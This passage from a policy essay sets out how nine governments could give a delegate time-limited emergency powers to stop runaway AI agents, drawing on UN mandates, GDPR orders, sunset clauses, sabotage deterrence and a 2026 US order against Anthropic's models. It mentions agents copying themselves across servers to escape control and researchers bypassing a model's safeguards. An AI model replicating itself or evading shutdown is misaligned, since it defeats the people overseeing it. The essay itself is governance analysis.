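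The opponents' case is stronger, because the Council had set the ceasefire and only the Council could end it. On March 7, 2003, Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised the prime minister that a reasonable case for revival existed but that a new resolution would be the safest legal course. Ten days later he told Parliament, without reservation, that the authority existed. No international court has ruled on the question.

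An end date in Resolution 678 would have removed most of the argument. Britain, the United States and Spain sought another resolution in early 2003 but withdrew their draft when they could not get it passed. If Resolution 678 had expired by then, they would have had no Council authority to claim. Since it had no end date, their opponents would have needed a new resolution to end it, which the United States or Britain could have vetoed.

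By 1996, Boutros-Ghali had warned that states may claim international approval "for measures not initially envisaged by the Council" (quoted in Sievers and Daws, 2023, *Multinational Security Support mission in Haiti as latest Council authorization*). An actor given enforcement power over AI incidents could do the same. If it had stopped a developer's agents in 2027 under a mandate with no end date, it might argue in 2030 that it needed no further permission to act against the developer's newest model, because that model descended from the same system.

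### Fixed terms in Rwanda, Somalia and Haiti

By Sievers and Daws' count, the Council has authorised states to take enforcement action in almost forty cases. It has put time limits on many of these authorisations, and three cases show how differently those limits can work.

#### Rwanda: two months

In June 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, France offered to send troops. Many states distrusted the offer because France had armed and trained the Rwandan government's army, and that government's allies were doing the killing. The UN Security Council approved the operation by ten votes to none, with five abstentions, and limited it to two months. The secretary-general could end it sooner if he found that the UN's own peacekeepers were ready.

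The Security Council had approved a force of 5,500 peacekeepers in May, but only a few hundred were in Rwanda in late July. France still left on August 21, although some aid agencies feared that its departure would cause another wave of refugees. The deadline had made France more acceptable as a delegate, despite distrust of it, and had put pressure on the UN to find a replacement. But the deadline could not control what happened during the two months. French troops protected thousands of people, but many organisers of the genocide escaped to Zaire through the zone that France held.

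#### Somali piracy: almost fourteen years

In June 2008, the Council let foreign navies pursue pirates into Somalia's territorial waters for six months. Somalia's transitional government had agreed, and only states that it named to the secretary-general could take part. In December the Council extended the power for twelve months, and then renewed it every year.

The International Maritime Bureau, which tracks piracy, counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011 and none in 2015. The Council kept renewing the power after that. In December 2021 it granted only three more months, and the power lapsed in March 2022.

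It's hard to say whether the later renewals were unnecessary, because the patrols may have helped stop the attacks, along with armed guards on merchant ships. Pirates hijacked the cargo ship *Ruen* in December 2023, after the lapse, but that does not show that the lapse was a mistake. Navies could still chase pirates on the high seas, and many warships had moved to the Red Sea in response to attacks from Yemen. A delegate that has kept an AI system offline for a month will face the same difficulty, since a quiet month could mean that the system is gone or that the blocks are working.

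#### Haiti: most of the first year lost

The Council authorised the Haiti mission on October 2, 2023, for an initial twelve months. Kenya had offered to lead it, but a Kenyan court blocked the deployment in January 2024. The first officers landed on June 25, almost nine months into the term.

The mission also relied on voluntary contributions, which covered much less than its estimated cost of about $600 million a year. Only about 1,000 of the planned 2,500 personnel were in Haiti well into the mission's second year, and they had too few armoured vehicles and no adequate air support. Meanwhile, armed gangs extended their control over most of the capital. On September 30, 2025, the Council voted to replace the mission with a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people and to create a UN office to supply it.

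Renewing the mandate in 2024 had fixed none of this, because the mission lacked resources rather than time. The governments that authorise an AI delegate should therefore confirm its staff and budget before they vote on an expiry date.

Drafters should also consider when the term starts. *Enforcement action by Member States authorized by the Security Council* describes two European operations whose terms began only once the force was operational. The operation in Chad and the Central African Republic had a one-year term from 2008, and the one in Bangui, the Central African capital, had a six-month term in 2014. An AI mandate could likewise run from the delegate's first order. It would then need a second limit, such as 30 days after the vote, so that an unused power does not stay available for years.

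### Norway's three-month ban on Meta

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a time-limited power that one national regulator can use quickly and a larger body can then extend. The GDPR applies in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

The regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters normally leads any case against it. For Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that country is Ireland. In urgent cases, Article 66 lets any national regulator take provisional measures, lasting up to three months, to protect people in its own territory (EDPB, 2023). It must send the other regulators its reasons without delay. If it believes that lasting measures are also urgent, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, for a binding decision.

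#### What happened

Meta used personal data, such as people's locations and browsing behaviour, to choose which advertisements to show them. In December 2022, the Board decided that Meta's contract with its users was not a suitable legal basis for this, and the Irish regulator ordered the company to comply. Meta then relied largely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use data for its own purposes if these do not override people's rights. The Irish regulator found that Meta had not shown that it complied.

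Norway's regulator, Datatilsynet, asked Ireland for help and got no answer by the legal deadline. On July 14, 2023, it temporarily banned Meta from using Norwegians' data for behavioural advertising on either of those legal grounds. Facebook and Instagram could stay online and show other advertisements.

Meta did not comply, so Datatilsynet fined it one million kroner a day from August 14. The Business Standard's *Norway court rules against Facebook owner Meta in privacy case* reports that this was $93,200 a day and that a court refused Meta's request to halt the fine. The daily fine was about one four-thousandth of Meta's average daily revenue that year, and it did not make the company change its advertising before the autumn.

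On September 26, Datatilsynet asked the Board to extend the ban. Fouche reported that the fine applied only in Norway and was due to expire on November 3. The Board made its decision on October 27, which was 31 days after the request. EDPB's *86th Plenary meeting* (2023) records that the Board gave the Irish regulator two weeks to ban the practice throughout the EEA, and that the ban would take effect a week after Ireland notified Meta. The decision affected about 250 million users, according to Fouche.

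Ireland adopted the ban on November 10. If it notified Meta the same day, the ban took effect on November 17, two weeks after Norway's order expired. Meta had announced by then that it would ask users for consent, so the gap may have done little harm. A two-week gap would matter far more if the order targeted AI agents that were copying themselves to new servers.

#### Was it an emergency?

Meta had used behavioural advertising for years, so it is fair to ask why banning it had become urgent. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Norwegian Decision Banning Behavioral Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* called Norway's order a misuse of the urgency procedure and said the order misread the court judgment it relied on.

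The Board disagreed about the urgency. It found a risk of serious and irreparable harm to users, and it noted that the GDPR presumes urgency when one regulator does not answer another's request for help in time. The presumption is useful because a slow lead regulator could otherwise block the other regulators. But it also lets them use the procedure to get round a slow regulator when nothing has suddenly gone wrong. An AI authorisation should distinguish delays by a regulator from emergencies, or governments will come to use emergency powers for ordinary disputes with a developer.

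#### The fine fails

Meta later challenged the daily fine, and Norway's privacy appeals board annulled it. According to the board's annual report, Personvernnemnda's *Årsmelding 2024* (2025), Datatilsynet had relied on a section of Norway's data protection act that allows daily fines, but the board read that section as covering only cases that do not cross borders. The board found no sign in the act's drafting history that the ministry had meant to allow fines for urgent orders under the GDPR, and it would have expected such a power to come with rules on appeals.

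By November 3, the fines had reached roughly 80 million kroner. The board's ruling did not cancel the temporary ban, which Meta could challenge only in court. Datatilsynet therefore had the power to forbid Meta's conduct but not to fine the company for each day it continued.

The nine governments could easily make the same mistake. If their national laws let the British institute order a cloud provider to stop a machine but set no penalty for refusing, the provider could wait for the order to expire. The laws should state the penalty and how to appeal. They should also let a temporary order continue until the decision that replaces it takes effect, but only up to a fixed limit of perhaps two extra weeks, so that nobody gains from delaying that decision.

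### A simple model of how long a term should be

A short term forces the governments to meet often, while a long one leaves the delegate with power after the emergency has ended. The following model illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers.

Let *T* be the length of each term in days and *L* the average length of an emergency. The governments will have to renew the power about *L*/*T* times. If each renewal costs *c*, in officials' time and delay, renewals cost *cL*/*T* in total. The emergency will end at some point during a term, on average about halfway through, so the power will last about *T*/2 days too long. If each of these days costs *h*, because innocent customers stay cut off or the delegate might misuse its power, the total cost is roughly:

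*cL*/*T* + *hT*/2

This total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2*cL*/*h*)

Suppose a renewal is as bad as five days of unneeded power, so *c* = 5 and *h* = 1. If an emergency lasts 30 days on average, the best term is √300, or about 17 days.

| Term | Cost of renewals | Cost of unneeded power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21.4 | 3.5 | 24.9 |
| 17 days | 8.8 | 8.5 | 17.3 |
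| 30 days | 5.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 45.0 | 46.7 |

A one-month limit is only slightly worse than a 17-day one, so the governments do not need to estimate the numbers precisely. A three-month limit, as in the GDPR, would be more than twice as bad.

If the average emergency lasts only three days, the formula gives about 5.5 days, but it is less reliable here because most emergencies would end before the first renewal. If emergencies are equally likely to end at any moment, however long they have already lasted, an exact calculation gives a little over four days.

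The value of *h* depends on the measure. Suspending a popular model harms many people each day, so *h* might be 20, and the best term for a 30-day emergency would fall to about four days. An order to preserve records harms few people, so *h* might be 0.1, and the best term would be about 55 days. One mandate could therefore set different end dates for different measures.

#### What the model leaves out

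The model assumes that nobody ends the power early, that the governments can tell at each renewal whether the emergency is over, and that they always renew the power if it is not. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a minister may be unreachable or a government may vote against renewal for reasons of its own.

If a needed renewal has a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and such a lapse causes a loss of 200 because the agents escape, then each renewal has an expected loss of 10 on top of the 5 it already had. The best term for a 30-day emergency rises from 17 days to 30.

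The governments could keep the term short and still reduce the risk of a mistaken lapse. They could vote several days before the expiry date, so that a failed vote leaves time for another. To limit the harm if the power does lapse, they could also let the delegate keep existing blocks in place for 48 hours, but not issue new orders.

### When renewal becomes routine

A sunset clause achieves little if the authorising body renews the power out of habit. In December 2001 the UN Security Council authorised a force in Afghanistan for six months, and the force stayed for thirteen years. In 2007 the Council authorised an African Union mission in Somalia, also for six months, and it lasted until another mission replaced it in 2022. The renewals had a reason, since both wars continued, but the original terms were a poor guide to how long the missions would last.

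An emergency power can last for decades when the person who holds it can also renew it, as American national emergencies show. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and to do that the president only has to publish a notice and inform Congress. Roughly fifty emergencies were in force at the end of 2025. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. Presidents were still renewing it more than four decades after the hostages came home in January 1981.

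The length of these emergencies does not prove abuse, since most of them support economic sanctions and Congress has often been content to leave them in place. But the president can now veto a decision by Congress to end an emergency. Originally, a vote of both houses was enough, but Congress changed the procedure after a 1983 Supreme Court ruling undermined this kind of vote. In 2019, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House of Representatives fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Congress did end the Covid emergency in 2023, with President Biden's signature.

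Emergency powers can also become ordinary law. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. By the time it ended in November 2017, a new law had put versions of several of the powers into the ordinary legal code until the end of 2020. Parliament later made them permanent. If the delegate's power over AI incidents proves convenient, governments will be similarly tempted to make it permanent by law while people are still frightened.

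South Africa's constitution makes later renewals harder than the first. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. A majority can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60 per cent. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed going further in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), with thresholds that rise to 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent.

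The same idea could work for the eight governments other than Britain. Five votes could approve the first renewal, six the second and seven any later one. From the third renewal on, any two governments could end the power during a real emergency by refusing to renew it, so this rule makes sense only if the members have ordinary laws to fall back on. Each renewal should also require someone other than the delegate to report which machines still run the agents and which blocks are still necessary. The governments could then drop the measures that no longer help and renew the rest.

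### Ending by date, condition or handover

An authorising body can also make a power end when a condition is met, such as the completion of a task, or when a successor arrives.

| How the power ends | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By date | A European-led force in Bunia, Congo, had authority until September 1, 2003 | Nobody has to interpret anything | The danger may not have passed |
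| By condition | States could remove and destroy Libya's remaining chemical weapons under a 2016 resolution | The power lasts as long as the task | Someone must judge whether the task is complete |
| By handover | A West African force in Liberia held the country in 2003 until UN peacekeepers relieved it | No gap in protection | The successor may come late |

Ending the power on a condition suited the Libyan chemical weapons operation because outsiders could check whether the condition had been met. States could use the power only on weapons that the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had identified. Danish ships took about 500 tonnes of chemicals out of Libya in 2016, a German facility destroyed them, and the organisation's inspectors could confirm the result. The power had no expiry date, but it had no further use once the chemicals were destroyed.

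It is hard to confirm that no copy of an AI system remains. California's report proposes that orders lapse when the danger has passed, and the effect of this rule depends heavily on who decides that it has. The delegate can always say that a dormant copy might exist, while the developer has a reason to declare the danger over on the first day.

A mandate's end date can also depend on an event. In 2006, the Council authorised a European force in Congo until four months after the first round of elections. An AI mandate could similarly end seven days after an outside evaluator last detected traffic from the agents. New traffic would restart the seven days, so the mandate would also need a final date that no finding could postpone.

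Handover would suit an AI incident that turns into a long clean-up. The British institute could stop the agents in the first week and then pass the remaining work to national cybersecurity agencies, which would act under their ordinary powers. The governments should name those agencies before the operation begins and set a deadline for them to take over. Otherwise the institute would have to stay in charge because no one else was ready.

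The safest mandate would combine these methods and end the power at whichever point came first. The resolution on Rwanda did this on a small scale by setting a two-month limit and providing for an earlier handover if peacekeepers were ready.

### What remains after the power has ended

Some actions have effects that outlast the authority to take them. The FBI's 2021 warrant lasted 14 days, but the web shells the FBI deleted under it stayed deleted. That permanence was uncontroversial, but it would be a problem if a delegate, on the last day of its authority, ordered a developer to delete the only copy of a model that later proved harmless.

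A block can also stay in place because nobody removes it. If the British network operator adds the relay's address to its filters on Sunday and hears nothing more, the filter may still be there a year later, when the address belongs to someone unrelated to the incident. Engineers can prevent this by giving each filter an expiry time, so that it disappears unless someone renews it. Every order from the delegate should include an expiry time no later than the end of the mandate.

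Seized property needs its own rule. In 2015 the Council let states seize boats that smugglers were using to carry migrants from Libya. The authority lasted one year, but states could still be holding boats after it ended. The resolution therefore required states to follow international law when they disposed of the boats, and to consider the interests of third parties who had acted in good faith. Seizing a rented server raises the same issue, because the server may hold the files of customers who had nothing to do with the agents.

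The nine governments could add four rules to the specimen mandate:

- All orders end with the mandate, unless a court or a national authority has confirmed them under ordinary law.
- The delegate must tell each recipient when an order ends, so that the recipient can reconnect machines and remove blocks.
- The delegate may not order anything it cannot reverse, such as deleting the last copy of a model, without a separate vote or a court order.
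- Within a week of the end date, an inspector from another signatory must check that the delegate has removed its software and given up its access.

The last rule matters because a delegate with a working password keeps much of its power, regardless of the annex's terms. The inspector should ask each cloud provider to close the delegate's accounts and then try to log in with the old credentials.

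## Why others should accept the arrangement

The specimen mandate binds people in nine countries, but the British institute's orders can affect people anywhere. Suppose the six rented machines in France share hardware with a mobile-payment service that has 30 million customers, nearly all of them in African and Asian countries outside the nine. When the institute orders the cloud provider to pause the machines, shopkeepers in those countries cannot take payments for five hours.

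The order is lawful because France agreed to such orders on its own territory. *Legality* means the law permits an act, while *legitimacy* means the people affected have good reason to accept it. In the block of flats, the caretaker may have to shut off everyone's water while he frees the valve. The owners' association can lawfully allow that, but the tenants also lose their water and have no vote in the association.

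The shopkeepers' governments cannot cancel the order, but the institute may soon need their help. If the agents move to a server in one of those countries, the institute can only ask that country's government for help, and a government whose payment system has just failed without warning may be slow to respond.

### Three grounds for accepting an order

One reason for a government to accept an order is that it agreed to the arrangement beforehand, or that someone who answers to it took part in the decision. In the payments example, neither happened. The nine governments could give every affected state a vote, but they would not know which states those were until the incident began. A standing invitation to join is more practical, since a state that declines has at least had the choice. But the invitation is worth little if joining requires laws, staff and equipment that a poor country can't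 afford.

Fair procedure can give outsiders a reason to accept a decision even when they have no vote. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not meet its rules for protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its appeals body accepted that protecting turtles could justify a trade ban, but ruled against how the United States had applied this one. American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others, and they had rejected applications without a hearing or written reasons. The United States changed its procedures and offered to negotiate. When Malaysia challenged the ban again, the United States won.

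The institute could meet a similar standard in the payments case. It would have to follow published rules, hear the payment company's objection as soon as it could, and give a London bank using the same hardware no better treatment than the company.

The third ground for acceptance is results. The shopkeepers may have good reason to accept five hours without payments if the agents would otherwise have emptied their accounts. But nobody can be sure of the results when the delegate issues the order, and the delegate has an interest in describing them favourably afterwards. The order may also benefit different people from those it harms. If the agents threatened only European hospitals, the shopkeepers would be going without payments for someone else's safety, and good results overall would give them less reason to accept the order.

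### Kosovo: illegal but legitimate

In March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Yugoslav forces' violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Security Council had not authorised the bombing, and Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution to do so. The bombing lasted 78 days and ended when Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo.

In 2000, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, an expert group initiated by Sweden's prime minister, judged NATO's intervention illegal because the UN Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the intervention freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. The commission saw the results as mixed, and estimated that NATO had killed about 500 civilians. Yugoslav forces killed most of their victims after the bombing started, and the commission concluded that the bombing had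 not provoked this campaign but had made it feasible.

Many governments rejected this reasoning. In April 2000, the Group of 77, then made up of more than 130 developing countries, declared that a right of humanitarian intervention had no basis in the UN Charter. Yugoslavia could not have bombed a NATO member on the same grounds, because only countries with powerful air forces can use such a right, and they also decide when to use it.

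The reply is that obeying the law can also lead to deaths. In April 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there to 270. The genocide killed roughly 800,000 people. In 1999 Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, asked whether a coalition ready to defend the victims should have stood aside if the Council had not promptly authorised it to act.

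The nine governments could face a version of Annan's question. Suppose the agents are disabling hospitals from a server in Virginia, the US government refuses to act, and the institute's engineers can break into the server from London. That would be illegal, but under the commission's reasoning it might still be excusable if the harm was severe, every other route had failed and breaking in was likely to work.

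Kosovo is an uncertain precedent because refugees and journalists had documented the violence before NATO acted. The evidence that an AI system is dangerous may exist only in a developer's logs, so a government could easily claim an emergency that outsiders could not check. The nine governments should therefore not write such an exception into the mandate. Officials who break the law to save lives should have to present their evidence and defend their choice afterwards to people they did not appoint.

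### Acting alone and mutual sabotage

States that do not trust a delegate can act by themselves. Israel did this in June 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, fearing that Iraq would build a nuclear weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Historians still disagree about whether the bombing delayed Iraq's nuclear programme or pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret one.

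In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that countries would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because the first country to build superintelligence might dominate the others. They expected each government to know this and hold back, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

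*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) places the threats on a ladder, where cyberattacks and corrupting models would be near the bottom and destroying data centres or chip supply chains would be near the top. To make deterrence more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to explain their ladders to one another, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them.

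Critics doubt that the threats would work. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side recognising an attack, but a government may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its main objection. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage may not stop a project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threats can deter only leaders who already believe them, and that better chips and algorithms would probably make any resulting balance temporary.

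Supporters reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the race to superintelligence creates these tensions whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is persuasive about governments' motives, but it does not show that the balance is stable. However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that states could deliberately improve their ability to monitor and sabotage rival projects.

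A further difficulty is that threats can deter only deliberate acts, and an AI incident may be an accident. OpenAI did not choose to let its agents attack Hugging Face. Fear of sabotage might have made the company more careful beforehand, but that fear could not have stopped the agents once the attack began. Mutual sabotage could also make an accident more dangerous, because a government whose data centres suddenly failed might blame a rival's sabotage for damage that runaway agents had caused.

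#### How a delegate would change the incentives

A delegate whom both sides trusted would give a worried government an alternative to sabotage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks a rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 100. Sabotage would halve the risk, which reduces the expected harm by 50. It also has a 4 per cent chance of starting a war that does 1,000 units of harm, which adds only 40, so sabotage is worthwhile.

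If a delegate would stop the dangerous system in time in 60 per cent of cases, the expected loss falls to 40 without sabotage. Sabotage would reduce that by only another 20 and would itself cause a loss of 40, so the government does better to wait. In this example, the delegate needs to succeed only slightly more than one time in five for waiting to be the better choice.

The result depends on what the worried government believes about the delegate. China would have no reason to expect the British institute to stop an American project, because the institute has no authority in Virginia. A delegate could reduce the risk of sabotage between the United States and China only if both governments agreed to let it act against their own developers, and neither is close to agreeing.

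### The American order of June 2026

The US order against Anthropic's models was also unilateral, though far milder than sabotage. It shows how other governments react when one country uses this kind of power without them.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for public use, and only a few cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

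The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The letter with the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and did not specify the security concern.

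#### The legal basis

The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, confirmed that the Commerce Department had relied on export controls, as Rozenshtein had expected. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered nearly all foreign nationals. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

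According to the essay, these provisions were probably not enough. The export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its replies. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23.

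#### Who had a say

Amazon had a part in the events that led to the order, and Anthropic had some contact with officials beforehand, but no published account describes Washington consulting its allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. The British government spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*.

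Other allies reacted by planning to depend less on the United States. At that week's G7 summit, President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). France's prime minister announced that civil servants would get a tool based on Mistral's technology, Bergen and Nussbaum reported in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

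#### How it ended

On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. By Anthropic's figures, its new filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused more harmless requests.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The department may restore the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change, Cyber Security News (2026) reported, and the second condition could cover almost anything.

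#### Judging the order

For people outside the United States, the order is weak on consent and procedure. Foreign users had no representative in the decision, and the department published neither a standard nor its reasons. It is also unclear whether officials treated similar companies alike. They imposed no export control on OpenAI, but they asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

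The results are harder to judge. Anthropic says that in its tests several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order achieved little, and defenders lost a useful tool. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, and the government has not published its own evidence. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have locked out some of the people best able to fix the problem.

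Even if a court eventually finds the order legal, foreign governments will have good reason to resent it. A delegate acting for nine governments would start with more consent than Washington had, but if it also gave no warning or reasons, the shopkeepers would notice little difference.

### A coalition of democracies

Days before the order, Amodei had proposed that democracies coordinate their AI rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. He treated universal participation as a longer-term hope, according to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026).

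There is a good case for starting with democracies, because their governments answer to voters and their courts can overrule officials. These countries already share intelligence and could agree on a delegate much sooner than the whole UN could. Ryan, who criticises the proposal, concedes that it is hard to design inspections that rivals will accept. Governments spent years negotiating ways to verify the ban on biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

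Ryan objects that the dangers will extend beyond the coalition's borders. Inspectors need access to wherever the risks are, which may be in countries the coalition excludes. He also notes that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a possible recipient of benefits, although many poorer countries have weak cyber defences and hospitals with little spare capacity. These countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules that others wrote for them. IPS Journal makes a similar complaint about the Security Council's September meeting, where the only speakers from the Global South were representatives of member countries.

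Ryan wants the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to rest with a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. That would improve representation, but a body that included every major rival might never agree to act. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has suggested an intermediate option, a group of "middle powers" in which Britain, Canada, European countries, Japan and South Korea would share computing resources. This would give its members more bargaining power with Washington and Beijing, but would do little for countries with few computing resources to share.

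The June order weakens one of the main arguments for a coalition of democracies, that its members can trust one another. Britain is one of America's closest allies, yet it could not get an exemption. But waiting for every country to agree would leave the shopkeepers unprotected. The nine governments can reasonably begin alone because they are mostly using power over their own territory. Their claim to act for anyone else will depend on how they treat the countries that have no vote.

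### What fairness costs in speed

Some safeguards take almost no time in an emergency, but others could delay the institute long enough to ruin the operation. Suppose the agents begin on six machines and double that number every two hours. They could reach about seven machines if the institute waits 30 minutes, and more than 24,000 if it waits 24 hours. The nine governments should therefore do as much of the work these safeguards require as possible before an incident or after the urgent orders have gone out.

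| Remedy | What outsiders gain | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | They can check whether the delegate followed its rules | About an hour of staff time, after the order |
| Rotating delegates | No country holds the power permanently | None in most incidents; days if a handover falls during one |
| Observers from rival states | Rivals can see that the operation is not an attack on them | Minutes if the observers have clearance; days or weeks if they do not |
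| Duty to consult | Affected governments can warn of harm that the delegate has missed | Thirty minutes with a deadline; no limit if the delegate needs their agreement |

The easiest remedy is for the institute to publish its reasons. The specimen mandate already requires it to record why it rejected milder measures, so it could publish that record and its evidence within a day. It would have to withhold details that might help the agents or other attackers, and release them once engineers had fixed the weaknesses.

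Rotating the power among countries may be less fair than it sounds, because few countries have an institute that can test advanced models. The power would either pass among the same rich countries or go to a delegate that was not ready. The governments could instead keep one technical team and rotate the official who commands it, with places for officials from countries outside the nine. If a term ended during an operation, the official in charge should stay until it ended or the mandate expired.

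**Observers from rival states** could do the most to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. After the Korean War, Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia, two nominated by each side, supervised parts of the armistice. American officers suspected the Polish and Czechoslovak members of spying, and in 1956 the UN Command expelled the inspection teams from the South. A Chinese observer at the British institute would arouse the same suspicion. She could be allowed to see the list of targets and the orders, but not model weights or unfixed vulnerabilities, and to call Beijing at any time. She should not be able to delay an order.

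**Consultation** would help the shopkeepers most directly. Their governments could register a contact who answered at night, as the nine governments would for their own reservations. Before pausing shared hardware, the duty officer would call that contact and allow 30 minutes for a reply, unless the agents were already causing serious harm. The contact could not veto the order but might tell her, for example, that the payment company had spare machines in another data centre and needed 20 minutes to switch to them.

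## Responsibility, review and compensation

Consultation will not prevent every mistake. Suppose the British institute's duty officer mistypes one address, and the French provider pauses machines that never ran the agents. The shopkeepers lose five hours of sales, and they could try to claim compensation from Britain, France, all nine governments or the cloud provider.

If the caretaker in the block of flats breaks into the wrong flat, its owner can probably claim for the door from the owners' association, because the caretaker was doing the association's work. It is much less certain that a comparable claim would succeed under international law.

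### Whose act it was

*Attribution* is the legal rule for determining whose act something counts as, and so who is responsible for it. The main statement of the rule for organisations such as the UN is a set of articles the International Law Commission adopted in June 2011. Their authority depends on whether governments and courts accept them, because they are not a treaty.

Under Article 4 of the *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (Centre for International Law, 2011), an organisation commits a wrongful act only if the act counts as its own and breaks one of its international obligations. When a state lends one of its bodies to an organisation, Article 7 attributes that body's conduct to the organisation if the organisation has "effective control" over the conduct. Under Article 17, an organisation is also responsible if it gets round its own obligations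 by authorising its members to do what it may not do itself. Article 19 leaves the members responsible for their own part in the act.

These articles cover only organisations with their own legal personality, and nine governments do not create such an organisation merely by signing a mandate. The Commission's 2001 articles on states would apply instead. The institute is part of the British state, so its mistake would count as Britain's act, even if the duty officer had exceeded her instructions. Hiring a company as the delegate would not release the governments from responsibility, because a company's conduct counts as a state's when the company acts on that state's instructions.

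### Kosovo: a responsible party that nobody could sue

On March 11, 2000, eight boys found unexploded cluster bombs that NATO had dropped the year before in the hills near Mitrovica in Kosovo. One boy threw a bomb in the air, and it killed Gadaf Behrami and blinded his brother. French troops were in charge of the area as part of KFOR, the NATO-led force that the Security Council had authorised. A French officer accepted that KFOR had known about the bombs for months but had not treated them as a high priority.

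In September 2000 the boys' father took France to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. A year later he complained to a claims office in Kosovo, which passed the complaint to its French counterpart. The French office rejected it in 2003 because mine clearance had become the UN's job. The court heard his case together with that of Ruzhdi Saramati, whom KFOR had detained for about six months on the orders of its commander.

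In *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found that the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over a mission and delegated only operational command. It gave five reasons. The UN Charter let the Council delegate to states and organisations, and this power was one it could delegate. The Council had delegated it expressly and in advance, had defined the task precisely enough, and had required reports. One permanent member could veto an end to the mission, but the judges did not think this reverse veto was enough to show that the Council had lost control.

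Saramati's detention was therefore the UN's act. The failure to clear the bombs was too, because the UN's own administration in Kosovo had taken over that task. But the Court could not hear either complaint, because the UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The UN also has immunity in national courts, so the complaints could not succeed against it there.

The five reasons mostly concern whether the Council had delegated properly, and the judges cited Sarooshi and Blokker, who wrote about that question. The reasons have little bearing on who could have told the French soldiers to fence off the bombs. By this reasoning, a precise AI mandate with strict reporting would protect the public in other ways but, perversely, make the delegate harder to sue.

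### Iraq: responsibility returns to Britain

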